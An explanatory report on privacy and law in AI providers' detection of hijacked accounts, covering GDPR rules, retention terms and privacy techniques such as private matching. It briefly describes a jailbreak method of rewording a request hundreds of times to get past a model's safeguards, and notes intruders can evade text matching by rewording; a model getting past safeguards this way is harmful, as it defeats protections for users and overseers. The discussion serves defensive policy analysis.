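An exception covers access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. The regulators accepted in 2012 that it can cover security cookies, such as those that detect repeated failed logins. A provider has a good case for applying the exception to a fingerprint used only to spot a stolen session on the user's own account. The case is much weaker if the provider also uses the fingerprint to link different people's accounts or shares it with other companies. Asking for consent wouldn't help much, since a thief using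 the account could refuse.

Typing rhythm can be even more sensitive. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data to include behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, except on special grounds, which include explicit consent but not legitimate interest.

Software that uses pointer movements only to tell people from bots probably falls outside the prohibition. Software that compares current typing with the account owner's stored profile probably falls within it, because its purpose is to confirm who is typing. In facial recognition, regulators treat confirming a claimed identity as biometric processing, just as they do identifying an unknown person. A provider that wanted to use typing profiles in Europe would therefore probably need explicit consent, and another kind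 of check for people who declined.

Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. If the provider relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

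Signing a subscriber out for five minutes probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but suspending a freelancer who needs the account to earn a living might be. If the accounting firm is a limited company, Article 22 doesn't protect it, because the right belongs to individuals. Its appeal rights therefore depend mostly on its contract.

Sharing risk scores between providers could also trigger EU rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A provider that shares scores may therefore have to handle appeals itself, rather than leaving them all to the recipient.

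For most business traffic, the provider is also the customer's processor. Article 28 requires a processor to use personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. A processor that chooses its own purposes becomes a controller under Article 28(10) and needs its own legal basis. Anthropic's *API and data retention* identifies Anthropic as the processor for its own API, and the cloud company as the processor for Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages. A contract that allows monitoring for misuse should make clear who is responsible for the monitoring.

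Many customers have promised others confidentiality. Companies that worked with Anthropic on its new safeguards said strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. They wanted their own trained staff to review any alarms. A law firm may have good reason to want its stolen key found, but that doesn't entitle it to show its clients' secrets to an AI company's investigators.

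### Why banks have a firmer legal basis

Article 2 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, part of the EU payment rules described earlier, requires banks to monitor transactions and lists factors they must consider, including stolen login details, signs of malware and abnormal use of the bank's own software. A bank can therefore rely on Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers processing needed to meet a legal obligation. Money-laundering law also requires banks to keep customer and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends.

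These duties apply to companies that handle payments or other people's money, and a provider doesn't become a bank by charging a customer's card for AI use. Article 32 of the GDPR requires the provider, like other companies, to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the models themselves. Neither law requires a provider to profile how its customers type or to keep their conversations.

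An AI provider can use the same mathematics that banks use to detect fraud, but it has to justify its use of each type of data separately. That seems reasonable, because a month of card payments reveals a lot about a person, but usually much less than a month of conversations.

### What providers keep in 2026

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company stores text from its strongest models. In one technique, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the model's safeguards. A provider that deletes each request immediately may never see the series. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags them, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records every access.

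Google has different terms for its two main routes to Gemini. Google's *Additional usage policies* cover the Gemini API, which a developer can sign up for directly. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* covers its cloud platform, where a customer with a negotiated Master Agreement is exempt by default from human review of its use of Google's own models. A small company on the standard online terms isn't exempt, so it gets less privacy than a customer with the bargaining power to negotiate.

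AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets customers forbid any storage. Amazon then blocks requests to any model that requires storage. When Microsoft detects signs of abuse, its automated software reviews samples of text, and Microsoft stores text for human reviewers where necessary.

| Service | Text kept for misuse checks | Option to keep none | If the provider suspects misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
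| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval | May end the exemption for particular models and customers after written notice, then keep and read flagged text |
| Anthropic API | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | By contract for older models; the newest need storage under the customer's control or special permission | May keep flagged conversations for up to 2 years |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | None mentioned in the policy | Authorized staff may read flagged text |
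| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; all text for up to 30 days with Fable, Mythos and several GPT models | Default exemption under a Master Agreement for most Google models; approval needed for outside models | Staff may read flagged prompts and contact the customer |
| Microsoft Azure | Flagged samples, for a period Microsoft doesn't specify | With Microsoft's approval | May limit access or ask the customer to allow human review again |
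| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model; up to 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A customer setting, which blocks models that require storage | Some models keep data for safety review |

The exceptions matter for hijacked accounts. Suppose a thief steals a key from a hospital with a no-retention contract and uses it to write attack code. If Anthropic's systems flag the conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, which helps in investigating the theft. But if the systems wrongly flag a doctor's question about a poison, Anthropic may keep that just as long.

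OpenAI's exception requires written notice in advance, so it can help with requests an intruder makes after the notice but can't recover earlier ones. The notice could also warn an intruder who can read the administrator's email. OpenAI reserves the exception for investigating or preventing severe risks, so it may not cover an intruder who only resells access.

Customers can't always easily tell who holds their text. In June 2026, AWS's instructions said Amazon would share prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic. Anthropic's current guide says stored data from Amazon Bedrock stays within the cloud provider's environment. Google Cloud's terms still require customers of the same two models to allow sharing with Anthropic.

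The terms also change. An April 2026 version of AWS's guide to abuse detection said that the process was fully automated and that no one reviewed prompts or answers. By August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that the company might store or review them in limited circumstances. A customer that chose Bedrock because it ruled out human review would have had to notice the change.

### Keeping a score instead of the text

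A classifier can read a request, record a score and discard the text. Anthropic says it does something similar for customers with no-retention contracts, keeping the results of its safety classifiers. Discarding the text hides the customer's requests from the provider's staff and from anyone who later breaks into its logs, but the provider can still notice a sudden rise in flagged requests.

A provider that deletes text can't run a better classifier on it later or easily check its mistakes. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the text, but doesn't say by how much. Apparently no provider has published a comparison for hijacked accounts.

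Scores also make appeals difficult. A November 2025 version of Anthropic's retention policy allowed the company to keep flagged text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A customer could therefore have a bad score on record for five years after the provider had deleted the text needed to check it. The customer could still defend itself with its own logs, if it had kept them that long. Deleting the score along with the text would be fairer, though the provider would lose a little history.

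### Summaries of many accounts

Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, summarizes how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. One model describes each conversation's topic, and software groups similar conversations. Another model describes each group, leaving out private details. Clio then removes groups with too few accounts or conversations and finally checks for anything that could identify a person.

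This kind of summary can expose coordinated abuse. Anthropic said it had found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. Summaries might also reveal an intruder who used 200 stolen keys for the same job.

Grouped summaries can miss a single stolen key. If the system drops every group with fewer than, say, 50 accounts, the payroll company's foreign scan either disappears or merges with the scans of honest security firms. The provider can lower the minimum or trace a group back to its accounts, but either change removes much of the privacy protection. Customers can't appeal against a general summary, but they don't need to until the provider uses it to pick out accounts.

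The hierarchical summaries that Sumers and colleagues proposed describe one user's session, so they avoid this weakness but don't hide the user. A sentence such as "drafts a reply to an employee who is disputing sick pay" is much shorter than the conversation but still reveals something private.

### Hashes and private matching

A provider can store a hash of an IP address or device description instead of the original. An ordinary hash of an IP address gives almost no protection. The older, still common format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer that tries a billion a second can test them all in under five seconds. A keyed hash adds a secret, which prevents this attack by anyone who doesn't have the secret. The provider has it, so keyed hashes protect customers much better from outsiders than from the provider.

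Hashing also hides similarity between addresses. Two addresses that differ only in their last number may well belong to the same operator, but their hashes look unrelated. The provider could also hash the first part of each address, but this would reveal a little more and match more innocent users with nearby addresses.

A similar method works on text. For its most sensitive Gemini model, Google Cloud may turn logged text into "anonymized shingles" and use them to analyze patterns. In computing, a shingle is normally a short run of consecutive words. For example, "scan these servers tonight" contains two three-word shingles, "scan these servers" and "these servers tonight". Google doesn't explain how it anonymizes the shingles, but a provider that stores only their hashes can find accounts that use nearly the same instructions without keeping readable sentences. An intruder can avoid a match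 by rewording each request, and customers of a popular coding agent will match one another without any misuse.

Two companies can go further with private set intersection, which finds the entries that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. Suppose company A has the address x and company B has the address y. Each picks a secret number, a and b, and H turns an address into a value suitable for the calculation:

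```
A sends H(x)^a       B returns H(x)^(ab)
B sends H(y)^b       A computes H(y)^(ab)
```

The calculation uses a mathematical system that makes it practically impossible to work backwards from the results to the secrets. The two final values match only if the addresses are the same. When they match, A learns that B has also seen x, but neither company learns the other's unmatched addresses. A dishonest company could still fill its list with guesses to find out what the other has recorded, so the two should limit the size of their lists.

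Private matching finds only exact matches, and it doesn't make a misleading match more reliable. If both lists contain a cloud service's address that 4,000 customers share, the method will report a meaningless match. It can also make appeals harder, because a suspended customer may not know that another company's list contributed to the suspension. Each company would have to record which alarms depended on a match and let the customer challenge the original entry.

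### Letting the customer hold the evidence

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer can hold the stored text while automated software searches it. This hides the text from the provider's staff, but the customer's own security team can still see it. An employee may reasonably mind a stranger at the provider reading their work less than a manager at their own company.

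Customers also lose some features. According to Anthropic's guide, customers under the new arrangement can't submit new jobs to its batch-processing service or run its hosted agents. A customer can appeal to OpenAI by sharing the relevant text, but the customer must have saved that text and be allowed to share it.

The customer still has to trust the software that reads its data. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes a possible solution. The protected hardware that runs the software also produces signed proof of exactly which code is running, and outsiders can compare that proof with code they have inspected. But misuse detectors need frequent updates, and outsiders must inspect each new version, which may be why Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems.

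CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's design feasible but difficult to verify. He also points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some data, and that zero retention leaves the customer to investigate. Unlike a large bank, a three-person accounting firm probably can't do that work.

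### The case for watching widely

The best argument for wide monitoring is that account hijacking harms privacy too. The hacktivist who used stolen keys copied about 140,000 people's records, including their political opinions. Those people lost far more privacy than anyone would have lost through an automated scan of the key owners' requests. A thief with a stolen chat session can also usually read the owner's past conversations, so customers who want privacy have a strong reason to want the provider to detect the thief.

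Some intrusions, such as those run by malware on the account owner's machine, leave little evidence outside the text. Anthropic argues that judging each interaction separately and deleting it immediately isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Storing the text also lets the provider tell victims what the thief did, which may matter more to them than the bill.

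### The case against

The first argument against storing conversation text is the lack of evidence that it is necessary. No major provider appears to have published how many hijacked accounts it catches with stored text and how many it would catch without it. The cases with the largest bills should have been detectable from usage volume alone, at least where the owner's normal use was low. Network allowlists and credential binding make many stolen credentials useless, and neither requires reading conversations. Providers that leave these protections off by default, or reserve them for large customers, have a weak case for needing everyone's conversations.

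Intruders can also steal stored text, and courts can demand it. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because it had nothing of theirs to preserve.

On balance, there is a good case for monitoring every account's credentials, networks and volume of use, and for checking individual requests automatically. The risk of account theft alone does not justify keeping readable text for a month. A provider may have a stronger reason to keep it for its most dangerous models, where missing a single intruder could lead to enormous harm, but that reasoning is much less convincing for a model that summarizes invoices.

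### Who gets the false alarms

False positives can fall very unfairly on some users without this showing in the average rate. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 honest subscribers, 2% of whom use privacy tools such as a VPN, which hides the user's address behind one shared with many strangers. The detector wrongly flags 20% of the privacy-tool users and 0.6% of everyone else.

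| Subscribers | Number | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use privacy tools | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Don't use privacy tools | 980,000 | 5,880 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,880 |

Users of privacy tools get 40% of the false alarms, although the overall false-alarm rate is only about 1%. A separate baseline for each person would help, because a new IP address means little for somebody who has one every day. The address's reputation would still count against these users, since abusers use the same VPNs. Removing reputation scores would be fairer, but when LinkedIn tested this, its system missed many more compromised accounts.

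Journalists can look suspicious in several ways at once, because they travel, borrow machines, hide their location to protect sources and ask about leaked documents. They may also be less able to prove that an account is theirs. In Google's study, only 38% of users on an unfamiliar device and network passed a phone prompt. A reporter who has left their usual phone at home to avoid surveillance would fail it.

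Content checks raise more false alarms for security researchers. At the error rates of Reflection AI's classifier, a researcher who asked 50 harmless cybersecurity questions a day would set off about 716 false alarms in 250 working days. A programmer with ten coding sessions a day would set off about 14. If each flag allowed the provider to keep the text for two years, the researcher would have far less privacy than the programmer under an identical no-retention contract. Providers don't publish which flags lead to longer storage, so the difference in privacy could be much smaller.

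A provider could measure these differences by testing its detector with volunteers who use VPNs, travel often or do security work. It shouldn't label every customer who might be a journalist, because the resulting list would be more dangerous than the false alarms. It could instead let anyone tie their sessions to a device or hardware key, and then give much less weight to the network they connect from. The reporter with a VPN could then prove that the session was genuine without revealing their location.
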